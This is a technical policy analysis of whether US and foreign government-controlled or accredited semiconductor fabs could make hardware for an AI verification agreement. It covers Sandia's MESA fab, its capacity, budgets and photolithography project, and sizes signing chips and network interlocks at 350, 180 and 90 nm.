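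It is unclear whether Sandia is still on schedule. The Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 request lists ASICs, transistors and sensing devices among MESA's products, but not FPGAs. This is consistent with an FPGA still in development, though the list is not complete. Until Sandia can show qualified CMOS8 parts, planners should design for CMOS7 and treat CMOS8 as a possible improvement.

### The output record

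In September 2016, Sanchez and Molley gave the SiFab's output as 1,000 6-inch wafer starts a year. That is about 20 a week, whereas a large commercial fab starts tens of thousands a month. Sanchez and Molley did not specify whether 1,000 was the fab's maximum or its usual load.

They also reported that MESA had delivered more than 30,000 silicon ASICs and more than 150,000 compound-semiconductor parts for three nuclear weapons programmes. Only about one part in six was silicon logic.

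GAO reported that MESA produced and delivered about 300,000 parts across 43 products in 2019. This figure is larger but less informative, because it covers both fabs and GAO did not count the silicon parts separately.

The period it covers is also uncertain. In its fiscal 2027 request, the Department of Energy wrote that MESA "has produced over 300,000 parts across 43 products", without giving a year. The identical number of products suggests that both statements come from the same data, and the department's wording could describe a running total. A running total would fit the earlier deliveries fairly well. A rise from 180,000 parts in 2016 to 300,000 in 2019 would mean about 40,000 a year, although the 2016 count covered only three weapons programmes.

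GAO's wording is more specific, so 300,000 in a single year is the better-supported reading. The difference matters to a planner because, if one in six parts was still silicon logic, MESA delivered about 50,000 ASICs a year on GAO's reading but only about 7,000 if the figure is a running total. At 1,000 wafers a year, that would be about 50 or 7 delivered chips per wafer.

A 6-inch wafer can hold several hundred small chips, so both results are low, though not necessarily because of poor yield. Weapons programmes order only the chips they need, and some wafers probably went to development and testing. Customers may therefore have taken far fewer chips than the fab could make.

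### Larger wafers and a plan to reach 2040

NNSA spent about $150 million between fiscal 2012 and 2019 to keep the SiFab running until 2025. About $27 million went on the building and its services, including two 20,000-gallon tanks for the system that supplies ultra-pure water. The other $123 million or so bought or refurbished production equipment. Before these upgrades, workers carried out some steps by hand on ageing machines.

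Part of the equipment money was for moving from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers. Commercial firms were offering less and less maintenance for 6-inch machines, while independent reviewers in January 2018 expected support for 8-inch machines to last for the foreseeable future. Sanchez and Molley had dated the transition to 2018, but in June 2020 GAO described it as still under way.

An 8-inch wafer has 1.8 times the area of a 6-inch one, so the SiFab could make roughly 1.8 times as many chips of a given size with the same number of wafer starts. If CMOS8 also delivered its full theoretical gain in density, each wafer would hold almost seven times as many transistors as a 6-inch CMOS7 wafer.

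NNSA once assumed that the SiFab could not operate beyond 2025 and considered building a replacement. In January 2018 the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre sponsored by the US Air Force, concluded that the fab could remain viable until 2040 if NNSA planned its repairs and equipment replacements well. NNSA dropped the replacement fab later that year and in 2019 approved a plan to spend about $1 billion over 20 years.

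Roughly $900 million of that was for maintaining the existing buildings and equipment, an average of $45 million a year. The most urgent work included about $50 million for electrical equipment and $5 million for the chemical distribution system. The money for CMOS8 and the FPGA was additional.

Sandia began the full life-extension programme in 2021. Sandia representatives told auditors for GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) that it costs about $36 million a year and that they expect it to keep MESA running through 2040. The programme is spending about a fifth less than the planned average, but it may not be behind, because planned spending varied from year to year and other budgets also pay for equipment. The Department of Energy still reports that many of MESA's facilities and tools are in poor condition and past the end of their intended lives, so the 2040 target depends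 on continued repairs.

### The photolithography project

The greatest concern is photolithography, the step that prints each layer's pattern onto the wafer through a mask. The SiFab has two machines for this, and their manufacturer no longer supports them. Every silicon product passes through them 28 to 44 times, so if both failed, production would stop, and so would the weapon programmes that depend on it.

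Sandia cannot replace its photolithography machines in the current building, because modern ones are too large and heavy for it. The MESA Photolithography Capability project would add about 30,000 square feet, including 6,700 square feet of clean room, where filtered air keeps dust away from the wafers. The clean room would hold four modern photolithography machines.

The project has become later and more expensive in the past year:

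| | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $400 million | $420 million |
| Money requested for that year | $40 million | $51 million |
| Final design complete | July–September 2027 | July–September 2028 |
| Construction approved | January–March 2028 | January–March 2029 |
| Project complete | October–December 2031 | October–December 2033 |

In a 2025 design study, Sandia estimated the cost at $332 million to $350 million. Independent reviewers thought this was optimistic. The Department of Energy cites their concerns and rising prices during the delay as reasons for the increase to $420 million.

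Congress caused part of the delay by authorising the project for fiscal 2026 without appropriating any money for it. President Trump signed the spending act that covers the department on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). GAO found no funding for the project in the act or its explanatory statement, and concluded that NNSA could not move forward before fiscal 2027.

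For fiscal 2027, the department has asked for $25 million for design and $26 million towards equipment and construction. Some of the equipment takes about 30 months to arrive, so the department wants to order it before the design is finished.

It is unclear whether Congress will provide the money. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills on 12 November. According to a headline on the House Appropriations Committee's website, the House sent Trump a bill to avert an October shutdown. Such stopgap bills usually extend the previous year's funding and bar new projects. The photolithography project had no construction funding in the previous year, so it would probably have to wait for a full-year act. As of early December 2026, only the request for $51 million is confirmed.

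A full appropriation for fiscal 2027 would cover only about an eighth of the cost. The department expects to request more than 60% of the total in fiscal 2030 or later, so the completion date depends on several future Congresses. The department's separate list of equipment purchases includes two replacement steppers for Sandia, at $10 million each. A stepper is a photolithography machine that prints a wafer one small area at a time. The list shows no money for either stepper through fiscal 2027.

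NNSA also wants to replace the whole SiFab with a new fab, the Microelectronic Components Capability. In 2019 it hoped to finish the building in 2030 and start making weapons chips there by 2035. But the department's goals for fiscal 2027 are only to finish comparing the alternatives and begin an early design. The building now looks very unlikely to be finished by 2030, and a planner should not count on the new fab for an agreement reached in the next several years.

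### Reliability, ageing and spare room

The two photolithography machines had a combined average downtime of 27.8% in 2023 and 65.7% in 2024. Much of the 2024 downtime was planned, because Sandia took one machine out of service during an 18-month project to replace an obsolete tool that supports it.

If that machine was out for all of 2024, and the published figure is a simple average of the two machines, the other was down roughly 31% of the time. That is close to the 2023 average, which suggests that, apart from that outage, the machines' reliability was poor but fairly steady.

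With two machines, production can usually continue when one breaks down. If each is down 27.8% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together about 8% of the time, or 28 days a year. When one machine is out for a long time, as happened in 2024, any fault in the other stops work on silicon chips.

Sandia's photolithography machines may still have time to process some extra wafers when they are working. At 1,000 wafers a year and 44 passes per wafer, they must print 44,000 layers a year. If the fab worked a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, with the 2023 level of downtime, each machine would have to print about 15 layers an hour while running. Production machines of this type can commonly print several tens of layers an hour, though small batches and frequent mask changes slow them down. The calculation covers only photolithography, and another step could be the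 bottleneck.

Clean-room space is scarcer. GAO reported in 2026 that, according to NNSA, MESA does not have enough even for NNSA's own needs. A verification chip made with existing equipment might need no extra space, but one that required a new processing step or a dedicated production line would be hard to accommodate.

In 2016, Sanchez and Molley wrote that MESA had the capacity to serve other government agencies. Their statement predates the recent downtime figures and GAO's warning about space, so it is evidence of willingness rather than of current capacity. The Department of Energy's rules allow its laboratories to work for outside customers if the work does not hinder the department's mission or compete with the private sector. Verification chips could qualify, but weapons work would take priority.

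A prototype would take up little of the fab's time. A batch of 25 wafers, a common size in the industry, would be 2.5% of the wafer starts reported in 2016. Regular production would be riskier, because a breakdown would delay both weapons chips and verification chips, and the weapons programmes would have first claim on the remaining capacity. An agreement that relied on Sandia would therefore need a reserve of finished chips or a second fab.

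The photolithography project should make the fab more reliable, but it may not create much room for new customers. Sandia plans to remove the old machines once the new ones are working, around the end of 2033 at the earliest. The department already intends to use the freed space for other equipment at high risk of failure.

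## Comparing other government-owned and accredited chip factories

A planner looking for a fab to back up Sandia would probably start with the US Defense Department, which owns one small fab, sponsors another at a research laboratory and has accredited commercial ones. Fabs in other countries matter too, because an agreement needs chips that both sides will accept.

### The Defense Department's own foundry

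The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Defense Department agency, has run a foundry (a fab that makes chips to other people's designs) since 2003 to replace chips that commercial makers no longer sell. According to a Defense Department budget document, DMEA licenses manufacturing processes from commercial firms and keeps them running for as long as the military needs them.

The foundry makes very few chips. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Hotline Allegations Concerning the Defense Microelectronics Activity* (2020) found that the foundry produced five batches of wafers between January 2014 and June 2019. These provided 400 packaged chips for a military communications system and 130 bare dies for research. Upkeep cost $32.4 million over the same period, or about $61,000 for each part delivered. DMEA uses the foundry only when it cannot find existing stock, a substitute or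 a willing manufacturer. In those years, it made nothing there for customers outside the Defense Department. It also buys its masks from a commercial company.

One of the five batches resembles work that a verification programme might need. It gave Air Force researchers 40 dies to test their chip inspection methods. Inspectors preparing for an AI agreement would want similar samples, and the foundry could handle such a small order.

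DMEA tried to build a more advanced replacement, but the estimated cost rose from $174 million to $367 million and the schedule slipped three years. Officials stopped construction in May 2019 after independent reviewers found that other sources offered the same capabilities for less. The Inspector General then asked the department to decide whether it still needed the old foundry. The foundry was still operating in 2023, when a contractor won a five-year deal worth up to $96.9 million to support it and related work, according to Quality Digest's *Blackwatch to Provide Engineering and Manufacturing Services for DMEA* (2023).

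### Lincoln Laboratory and other routes to a prototype

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Massachusetts, for the Defense Department. The laboratory's *Microsystems Prototyping Foundry* (2023) calls its fab the US government's most capable. The fab has 90 nm equipment for 200 mm (8-inch) wafers. In theory, a 90 nm chip could hold about 15 times as many transistors as a 350 nm chip of the same size.

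About 60 people work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory's fab in three shifts, five days a week, according to the laboratory's *Microelectronics Laboratory*. They support more than 40 programmes, which suggests many small batches and little repeat production. Outside customers can use the fab under a test agreement, and companies can sponsor joint research. The engineers will adapt the process to a customer's design or carry out a single manufacturing step. That flexibility helps with prototypes, but a production line needs a process that stays the same from batch to batch.

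Lincoln Laboratory has also developed a "fully depleted" silicon-on-insulator process, whose silicon islands are too thin to have the neutral region that can amplify a radiation pulse in Sandia's chips. MIT News' *Lincoln Laboratory transfers integrated circuit process to industry* reports that the laboratory transferred this process to SkyWater Technology, a commercial foundry in Minnesota. A team could therefore test a design at the laboratory and might need fewer changes than usual to produce it commercially.

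The Microelectronics Commons is another way to get a prototype made. The Defense Department set it up with money from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and chose eight regional hubs in 2023. In each hub, universities, companies and laboratories work together to help new chip technology reach a fab. The University of Southern California leads one of them, and its Information Sciences Institute runs MOSIS 2.0, a service that connects designers with fabs. The institute's *Advanced Foundry Capabilities Through MOSIS 2.0* describes options ranging from a share of one wafer to dedicated production. The facilities it describes specialise in high-frequency radio chips, so a planner would need to find a partner with an ordinary digital process.

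### Three unnamed fabs in the 2018 study

NNSA's January 2018 study of alternatives to MESA considered three other government-owned fabs, which GAO did not name. Two belonged to the federal government and made chips for the Defense Department, and the third was a state-funded research facility.

None of the three fabs was ready to take over Sandia's work. One had limited production capacity and no known plans to expand soon. Another had never run a full-scale production process. The third needed production line upgrades that would probably cost less than $50 million. GAO did not say who owns which fab. The two federal ones could plausibly be DMEA's foundry and Lincoln Laboratory's, but this is a guess.

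The study assessed the fabs against the needs of nuclear weapons, so a verification programme might not need the same upgrades. The fabs' lack of production experience would still be a problem, because a fab that can make a few good chips may struggle to make thousands with a steady yield.

### SkyWater

GAO also reported that in October 2019 the Defense Department awarded a contract worth up to $170 million to an American commercial fab, which it did not name. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department to Develop Strategic Manufacturing Capability for Radiation-Hardened Microelectronics* (2019) identifies the company as SkyWater, and SkyWater (2019) gives the same maximum value, with $80 million for the first phase. The money was for adapting SkyWater's 90 nm process to silicon-on-insulator wafers and adding copper wiring. The department expected the resulting chips to be two to three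 generations ahead of the radiation-hardened parts then available, which used a 150 nm process.

The department planned to adapt the process within two years. In 2022 it awarded SkyWater another $99 million, and the company expected to finish qualifying the process by the end of 2024, according to GovCon Wire's *SkyWater Receives $99M DOD Funds to Productize Rad-Hard Semiconductor Tech* (2022). It is unclear whether SkyWater met that date, but this matters little for AI verification, which could use one of SkyWater's ordinary processes.

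As part of the early work, SkyWater created an embedded FPGA, a block of configurable logic that designers can include in an otherwise fixed chip. A verification chip with such a block could accept some changes to the rules after manufacture.

IonQ, an American quantum computing company, completed a $1.8 billion takeover of SkyWater on 31 July 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). SkyWater is now a subsidiary but still makes chips for other customers. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, from the US Federal Trade Commission, notes that some of these customers compete with IonQ (Meador, 2026). The takeover shows that an accredited supplier can change owners while a long agreement is in force.

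In June 2025, SkyWater bought a 200 mm fab in Austin, Texas, from the German chipmaker Infineon, adding about 400,000 wafer starts a year to its capacity, according to SemiWiki. That is 400 times the figure Sandia staff gave for their silicon fab in 2016, and the wafers are larger. SkyWater can't offer all of this capacity to new customers, because Infineon signed a long-term agreement to keep buying chips from the plant (Infineon, 2025). SkyWater describes itself as an accredited foundry but doesn't specify which sites the accreditation covers, so a planner should check whether it includes the Austin fab before relying on it.

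### What accreditation certifies

*Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* traces the Defense Department's accreditation of chip suppliers to its October 2003 decision that custom chips for its critical systems needed a trusted source, and to interim guidance the following January. DMEA runs the scheme, known as the Trusted Foundry programme. The National Security Agency (NSA) accredits DMEA itself, because DMEA has its own foundry.

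DMEA accredits suppliers for particular services, such as design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging or testing, so a company accredited for one may not be accredited for another. DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate for the defence company BAE Systems, lists the approved fields and was valid for two years. It places the company in Category 1A, which corresponds to the department's most important systems.

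To qualify, a supplier must satisfy DMEA about the people and processes involved. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* says that trusted sources must keep an assured chain of custody (control over who holds the chips at each stage), guard against supply interruptions, prevent tampering, and protect the chips from unauthorised reverse engineering. A trusted fab's accreditation may not cover every step of production. Lincoln Laboratory, for example, holds Category 1A accreditation for design, fabrication and packaging, but its brochure does not list mask-making or testing.

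An accreditation certificate does not show that a particular chip is free of hidden circuits. A trojan could enter through design software or a block of circuitry that the designer bought from another company, and an honest fab would manufacture it as designed. Accreditation also does not require American ownership. The largest shareholder of GlobalFoundries, one of the most important accredited suppliers, is Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company.

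The rule against reverse engineering would also complicate an international agreement. It protects chips from unauthorised "evaluation of their possible vulnerabilities", but a treaty partner would want to carry out that kind of evaluation. The US government would have to authorise the partner's tests, and a fab that also makes secret military chips might resist letting foreign experts study its processes.

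### From trusted fabs towards measured assurance

Relying on accredited fabs also limited the department's choice of chips. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concluded that the Trusted Foundry programme had limited the department's opportunities to form partnerships. The programme also did not cover most military electronics. A participant in an earlier National Academies discussion noted that the rules applied to custom chips, while most of the electronics in critical systems were off-the-shelf parts.

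In July 2020 the Department of Defense began moving towards "quantifiable assurance". It would buy advanced custom chips from commercial fabs and gather evidence about the chips and their production, so that its confidence in them would depend less on the supplier's status. A programme page describes the approach as "zero-trust" and lists reducing dependence on sole-source foundries among its aims.

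The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that officials had missed a legal deadline of 1 January 2021 for setting the security standards the transition required. They had wanted NSA to help lead the work by analysing threats, but NSA declined because it could not expand its capacity in time. The laboratories that were supposed to help also had more requests than they could handle. A treaty body that planned to examine chips itself could face the same shortage of experts.

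The Department of Defense never dropped accreditation. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) reports that Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, called the choice between the two approaches a false dichotomy. The current rules combine them. The department's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) still requires accredited suppliers for custom chips in important systems, unless none is available and a senior official approves an exception. It also requires a yearly review of each accreditation.

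The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) then gave equal standing to "evidence-based assurance" as a way of meeting the department's needs, though it kept a preference for accredited suppliers of custom chips. The evidence can include test results, the chip's security features, and the use of an accredited supplier.

NSA published more detailed technical guidance on 25 August 2026, consisting of a catalogue of threats to ASICs and a set of practices for countering them, both listed in its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, explains that the practices are the first of three planned levels. They apply to chips whose failure would noticeably weaken a government capability without removing its essential parts. NSA calls for extra checks on any part of a chip's development that takes place outside accredited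 suppliers.

This newer approach suits an agreement between rivals better than accreditation does, because the other side's engineers could repeat a measurement. However, the guidance was written for American programmes and assumes that the checkers are on the buyer's side.

### The other accredited suppliers

In its 2020 audit, the DoD Inspector General reported 77 accredited commercial suppliers in the United States. Some may be accredited only for steps other than fabrication, such as design or packaging, so this is not a count of fabs.

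GlobalFoundries offers the most modern process among the accredited fabs discussed here. Its plant in Malta, New York, makes chips at 12 nm on 300 mm wafers and has Category 1A accreditation, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*. In September 2023, the Defense Department signed a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion for access to the company's technology (Munoz, 2023). The previous contract limited access to projects with a government sponsor. A US agency responsible for verification could presumably act as sponsor, but an international body might not qualify.

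Accredited fabs with older processes could make simpler devices. The chipmaker onsemi received Category 1A accreditation for its plant in East Fishkill, New York, in October 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024). Jazz Semiconductor Trusted Foundry gives defence customers access to the 500 nm to 45 nm processes of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company. Its Display Week entry, *JSTF*, lists several American sites, some of which other companies own.

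The department also plans to sign contracts with several American foundries so that military programmes can get access to them faster, according to GovCon Wire's *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*. Each foundry must already have production-qualified processes, which would rule out a laboratory that makes only prototypes.

### Government-controlled fabs abroad

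Other governments publish less about their fabs, and most of the details below date from 2025 or earlier. A planner would need to confirm them with those governments.

India's Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali is the closest foreign counterpart to Sandia's silicon fab. The Indian government owns it, and it makes 180 nm chips on 200 mm wafers with a process originally from Tower. Its main work has been for India's space programme, including Vikram 3201, a 32-bit processor for launch rockets. It also makes chips designed by Indian students, so it has some experience with outside customers. Since it can make a 32-bit processor, it could probably make a signing chip. But India would not be a neutral supplier for a US-China agreement, because it has a disputed border with China and close defence ties with the United States.

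China has state-controlled fabs with much newer processes. State-backed investors are the largest shareholders in SMIC, which has made 7 nm processors for Huawei's phones since 2023. Shanghai's city government controls Hua Hong, which makes large numbers of chips on older processes. The state defence company China Electronics Technology Group also has research institutes that make military chips, but it publishes little about their capacity. China could therefore use a supplier under state influence without going back to a 1990s process. SMIC is under US export restrictions, which could complicate any joint work with American engineers.

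Russia's main candidate is Mikron, near Moscow, which makes chips at 180 nm and 90 nm on 200 mm wafers. The state corporation Rostec helped found the group that owns it. Mikron obtained both processes from the European company STMicroelectronics. Western sanctions now restrict Mikron's access to equipment and spare parts.

European governments own some fabs outright and hold shares in other chipmakers. The German state of Brandenburg owns IHP, a research institute that makes 130 nm chips on 200 mm wafers, which outside designers can share. France and Italy together hold more than a quarter of STMicroelectronics, a large commercial manufacturer. Britain's Ministry of Defence bought a fab in County Durham in 2024, but the plant works with gallium arsenide, so it would be a poor choice for digital logic.

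IHP has an unusual advantage for an agreement between rivals because it has published the design kit for its 130 nm process, which contains the rules and component models that engineers need to lay out a chip. SkyWater published a similar kit for its own 130 nm process in 2020, in a project with Google. Engineers in any country can study these kits without signing a secrecy agreement. The kits would make it easier for both sides to examine the same layout, though they do not show everything that happens inside the fab.

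### Government control against a modern process

The table compares the main candidates, with Sandia included for reference.

| Fab | Owner or controller | Node | Wafer size | Known output or capacity | Main purpose | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia silicon fab | US Energy Department | 350 nm; 180 nm planned | 150 mm, moving to 200 mm | 1,000 wafer starts a year (2016) | Nuclear weapons | Possible, but weapons come first |
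| DMEA foundry | US Defense Department | Unclear | Unclear | Five batches in 5.5 years | Obsolete military chips | Last resort |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT, for the Defense Department | 90 nm | 200 mm | Unclear; about 60 staff | Research and prototypes | Test agreements and joint research |
| SkyWater, Minnesota | IonQ | 130 nm and 90 nm | 200 mm | Unclear | Commercial and defence chips | Yes |
| SkyWater, Texas | IonQ | Includes 130 nm | 200 mm | About 400,000 wafer starts a year | Commercial chips | Yes, but Infineon has a supply agreement |
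| GlobalFoundries, Malta | Mubadala is the largest shareholder | 12 nm | 300 mm | Large commercial volumes | Commercial and defence chips | Yes; accredited route needs a US government sponsor |
| Semi-Conductor Laboratory | Indian government | 180 nm | 200 mm | Unclear | Space electronics | Some, including student designs |
| Hua Hong | Shanghai city government | Mostly 55 nm and older | 200 mm and 300 mm | Large commercial volumes | Commercial chips | Yes |
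| Mikron | Group co-founded by Rostec | 180 nm and 90 nm | 200 mm | Unclear | Russian state and commercial chips | Unclear; under sanctions |
| IHP | German state of Brandenburg | 130 nm | 200 mm | Unclear | Research and prototypes | Yes, through shared wafers |

In the United States, newer chip processes generally come with less government control. Sandia's 350 nm process is under close government control. Lincoln Laboratory reaches 90 nm under a government contract, but it is set up for prototypes. Large-scale production at 90 nm would require a private company such as SkyWater, and 12 nm would require a large commercial manufacturer whose biggest shareholder is a foreign state.

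A 90 nm or 130 nm process is more than adequate for tamper sensors and signing chips. A sensible American plan would be to prove the design at Lincoln Laboratory and produce it at SkyWater, with Sandia making a small number of chips if the US government wanted a source it fully controlled. Finding a fab for devices that hash or encrypt live traffic is harder, because they may need a process that no American government fab can offer.

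The 130–180 nm range looks especially promising for an international agreement, because American, Chinese, Indian, Russian and German fabs all have processes in or near it. If the agreement called for parallel production, each side could make a simple chip in its own country. Engineers would still have to redo much of the layout for each fab, since two processes with the same node name can have different design rules.

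## Fitting the device to an old manufacturing process

Whether an old fab can make a verification device depends on four limits: how many logic gates fit on the chip, how fast they switch, how much memory fits beside them, and how quickly data can get in and out. At 350 nm, a signing chip or a tamper sensor can stay within all four if its designers keep memory use low. An interlock on a modern network link exceeds the data speed limit even at 90 nm, because the available input and output circuits are too slow.

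### Capability at 350, 180 and 90 nm

*Sandia Rad-Hard, Fast-Turn Structured ASIC* (Ma, Teifel and Flores, 2011) gives fairly detailed figures for CMOS7, Sandia's 350 nm process. A typical custom chip holds 8,000 to 10,000 logic gates per square millimetre and can run at up to 100 MHz (100 million clock cycles a second), or 50 MHz if it includes working memory.

Memory takes up a lot of room. Eiger, a digital version of Sandia's part-finished ViArray chips, holds 3,100 gates and 4.1 kilobits of memory per square millimetre, according to Ma and colleagues. At the usual gate density, the gates would fill 31% to 39% of that area, and the memory fills the rest. A square millimetre of memory alone would therefore hold 6 to 7 kilobits, which is less than one kilobyte.

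For other nodes, Aeroflex's *Mil/Aero ASIC Brochure* compares hardened chips from 600 nm to 90 nm. Aeroflex designed the chips and paid outside fabs to make the wafers, so its figures are only a guide to what Sandia could achieve.

| | 350 nm | 180 nm | 90 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per mm² | 8,000–10,000 | 30,000–38,000 (est.) | 120,000–150,000 (est.) |
| Usable gates on one chip | 1.5 million | 8 million | 15–50 million |
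| Delay through one gate | 140 picoseconds | 50 picoseconds | 6 picoseconds |
| Clock speed without memory | 100 MHz | 200 MHz (est.) | 400 MHz (est.) |
| Power per gate per MHz | 150 nanowatts | 20 nanowatts | 7 nanowatts |
| Memory per mm² | 6–7 kilobits (est.) | 23–25 kilobits (est.) | 90–100 kilobits (est.) |
| Signal connections | About 425 | About 1,024 | About 1,024 |
| Fast serial links | None listed | None listed | 10 Gb/s per lane |

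The density estimates assume that circuits shrink in proportion to the node name. The 180 nm clock speed assumes that CMOS8 will be twice as fast as CMOS7, as NNSA expects. The 90 nm clock speed matches the speed Aeroflex gives for its memory blocks at that node. Aeroflex also lists much higher "toggle" frequencies, such as 375 MHz at 350 nm, but these measure how fast a single storage element can switch. A working chip runs slower because a signal must pass through many gates in each clock cycle. At 350 nm, passing through about 70 gates in a row takes a full cycle at 100 MHz.

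Sandia could not use the 90 nm column with its present equipment. Sandia's *Capabilities Overview* lists a resolution of 110 nm for MESA's deep-ultraviolet lithography, and in 2016 Sanchez and Molley listed a 90 nm process only as under consideration. A planner who needs 90 nm would have to turn to Lincoln Laboratory or SkyWater.

CMOS8 is closer but not ready for production. Sandia National Laboratories' *National Security*, a summary of recent work, puts the process at technology readiness level 5 and manufacturing readiness level 4. On the usual scales, this means parts have worked in a realistic setting and the fab can make them under laboratory conditions.

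Radiation hardening explains only part of the gap between these processes and modern ones. *Enabling Guaranteed Correctness and Leading Edge Performance under Radiation* (Feinberg, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2021) shows that commercial 14 nm chips do more than 1,000 times as much arithmetic per watt as chips from hardened processes. Most of that difference probably comes from the age of the hardened processes. At the same node, the speed penalty from hardening can be small. *A Rad-hard FPGA Tile for Embedded & Platform FPGA Applications* (Teifel, 2018) reports that Sandia's hardened 180 nm FPGA logic has delays similar to those of a commercial 180 nm FPGA.

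The penalty in area is probably larger. Commercial 350 nm processes typically fitted about 15,000 to 20,000 gates into a square millimetre, so hardening may roughly halve CMOS7's density. The connections that hold each transistor's island of silicon at a fixed voltage take up some of the space. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services* also describes high-value resistors that stop a pulse of charge from flipping a stored bit. These resistors also slow deliberate changes to the bit, which may be one reason chips with memory run at half the speed.

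### A signing chip

The specification for the signing chip allowed 250,000 gates and 128 kilobytes of working memory. In CMOS7, the gates would take a manageable 25 to 31 square millimetres, but the memory would take another 150 to 170. Eiger's whole array of logic and memory covers only about 90 square millimetres, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect.

This makes it hard to reuse existing designs unchanged. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, to make a trusted processor. But OpenTitan's main design has 128 kilobytes of working memory and a megabyte of flash storage, which CMOS7 does not offer as a standard feature.

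A hash-based signature would allow a much smaller chip because it needs only a hash circuit, which the chip must have anyway to check firmware. Hash-based signatures also resist quantum computers.

To prepare a signature, the chip generates 67 secret numbers and hashes each one 15 times in a row, forming 67 chains. It publishes a single hash of all the chain ends. To sign a message, it hashes the message, writes the result as 64 base-16 digits, and adds three check digits. Each digit sets how far to go along one chain, and the values at those points form the signature. Anyone can check the signature by hashing each value to the end of its chain, hashing the ends together, and comparing the result with the published hash. A forger would have to work backwards along at least one chain, which is not feasible.

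Each set of chains can safely sign only one message, so the chip groups 1,024 sets under one key and uses a second layer of the same kind to certify new groups. Together the two layers allow about a million signatures. Signing once an hour for five years would use about 44,000.

The table gives a possible design. The gate counts and the program memory's area are assumptions, and the other areas are calculated from Sandia's densities.

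| Part | Size | Area at 350 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Small 32-bit processor | 40,000 gates | 4–5 mm² |
| SHA-256 hash engine, also used for signatures | 20,000 gates | 2–2.5 mm² |
| Random numbers, control, input and output | 40,000 gates | 4–5 mm² |
| Working memory | 16 KB | 19–22 mm² |
| Key store and signature counter | 4 KB | 5 mm² |
| Fixed program memory | 32 KB | 10 mm² |
| Contacts and wiring at the edge | | About 10 mm² |
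| **Total** | | **About 55–60 mm²** |

The whole chip would measure less than 8 millimetres on a side. Its area would shrink to around 15 square millimetres at 180 nm and around 4 at 90 nm, though the contacts would shrink less than the circuits.

Sandia might not need a fully custom chip. Eiger has 276,000 gates, 46 kilobytes of working memory and 48 kilobytes of fixed memory, so this design would fit and leave most of the gates unused. The fab would need only one custom mask. Ma and colleagues estimate that ViArray requires a fifth to a tenth of the development time and one-time engineering cost of a fully custom chip.

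SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes data in blocks of 64 bytes. A simple circuit takes about 65 clock cycles per block. If moving the data takes another 135 cycles, each hash takes 4 microseconds at 50 MHz. One set of chains needs about 1,100 hashes, so the chip could rebuild a group of 1,024 sets in about 4.5 seconds. If it saved a few kilobytes of intermediate results, it would need only about 7,000 hashes per signature, which would take roughly 30 milliseconds. Either approach is fast enough for a chip that signs once an hour. Checking a signature on a firmware update would take about 4 milliseconds.

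At 200 cycles per block, the chip could hash 16 megabytes of firmware per second at start-up, well above the 6.4 megabytes per second it needs. Based on Aeroflex's figures, 100,000 gates running at 50 MHz would draw about 0.75 watts, which is negligible compared with an accelerator's power draw.

Storing the counter is harder. If the host could reset it, the chip would use the same chains twice and reveal enough secret values for a forgery. The counter must therefore survive a power cut. *Sandia National Laboratories Microsystems Capabilities* (McCormick, 2020) lists memory that keeps its contents without power as a non-standard option for CMOS7, and describes it as a prototype. Sandia is also developing a hardened ferroelectric memory for its fab, according to its *Facing radiation challenges head on*. Until one of these is ready, a small battery could preserve both the counter and the key.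 If the battery failed, the chip would lose both and could no longer sign anything.

Designers could add some configurable logic at 180 nm for rules that may change. Teifel's hardened FPGA block has 2,520 lookup tables (small circuits that engineers can set to perform different logic functions) and 20 kilobits of memory. Four blocks have 10,080 lookup tables, probably enough for a small processor and a hash engine.

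### An interlock on a 400-gigabit link

Suppose the chip must hash all traffic on a 400-gigabit-per-second network link. At 350 nm and 100 MHz, a SHA-256 circuit that takes 65 cycles per 512-bit block hashes about 0.79 gigabits per second, so the chip would need 508 of these circuits to keep up with the link in one direction.

The table assumes 20,000 gates per circuit and covers only hashing. An interlock that worked in both directions would need twice as much of everything.

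| | 350 nm | 180 nm | 90 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one hash circuit | 0.79 Gb/s | 1.6 Gb/s | 3.2 Gb/s |
| Circuits needed | 508 | 254 | 127 |
| Total gates | 10.2 million | 5.1 million | 2.5 million |
| Area | 1,020–1,270 mm² | 130–170 mm² | 17–21 mm² |
| Power | 152 W | 20 W | 7 W |
| Fastest serial lane listed | None | None | 10 Gb/s |

At 350 nm, the circuits would not fit on one chip. They would take up more than the 860 or so square millimetres that standard modern lithography machines can print in one exposure, and Aeroflex's limit of 1.5 million gates per chip implies seven chips. The power would be difficult but not impossible to handle. Aeroflex's power figure assumes a 20% duty cycle, and hash circuits switch more often than most logic, so the real power could be two or three times higher.

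At 180 nm, both problems largely disappear. About 5 million gates would fit on one chip, and fans or a heat sink could remove 20 watts of heat.

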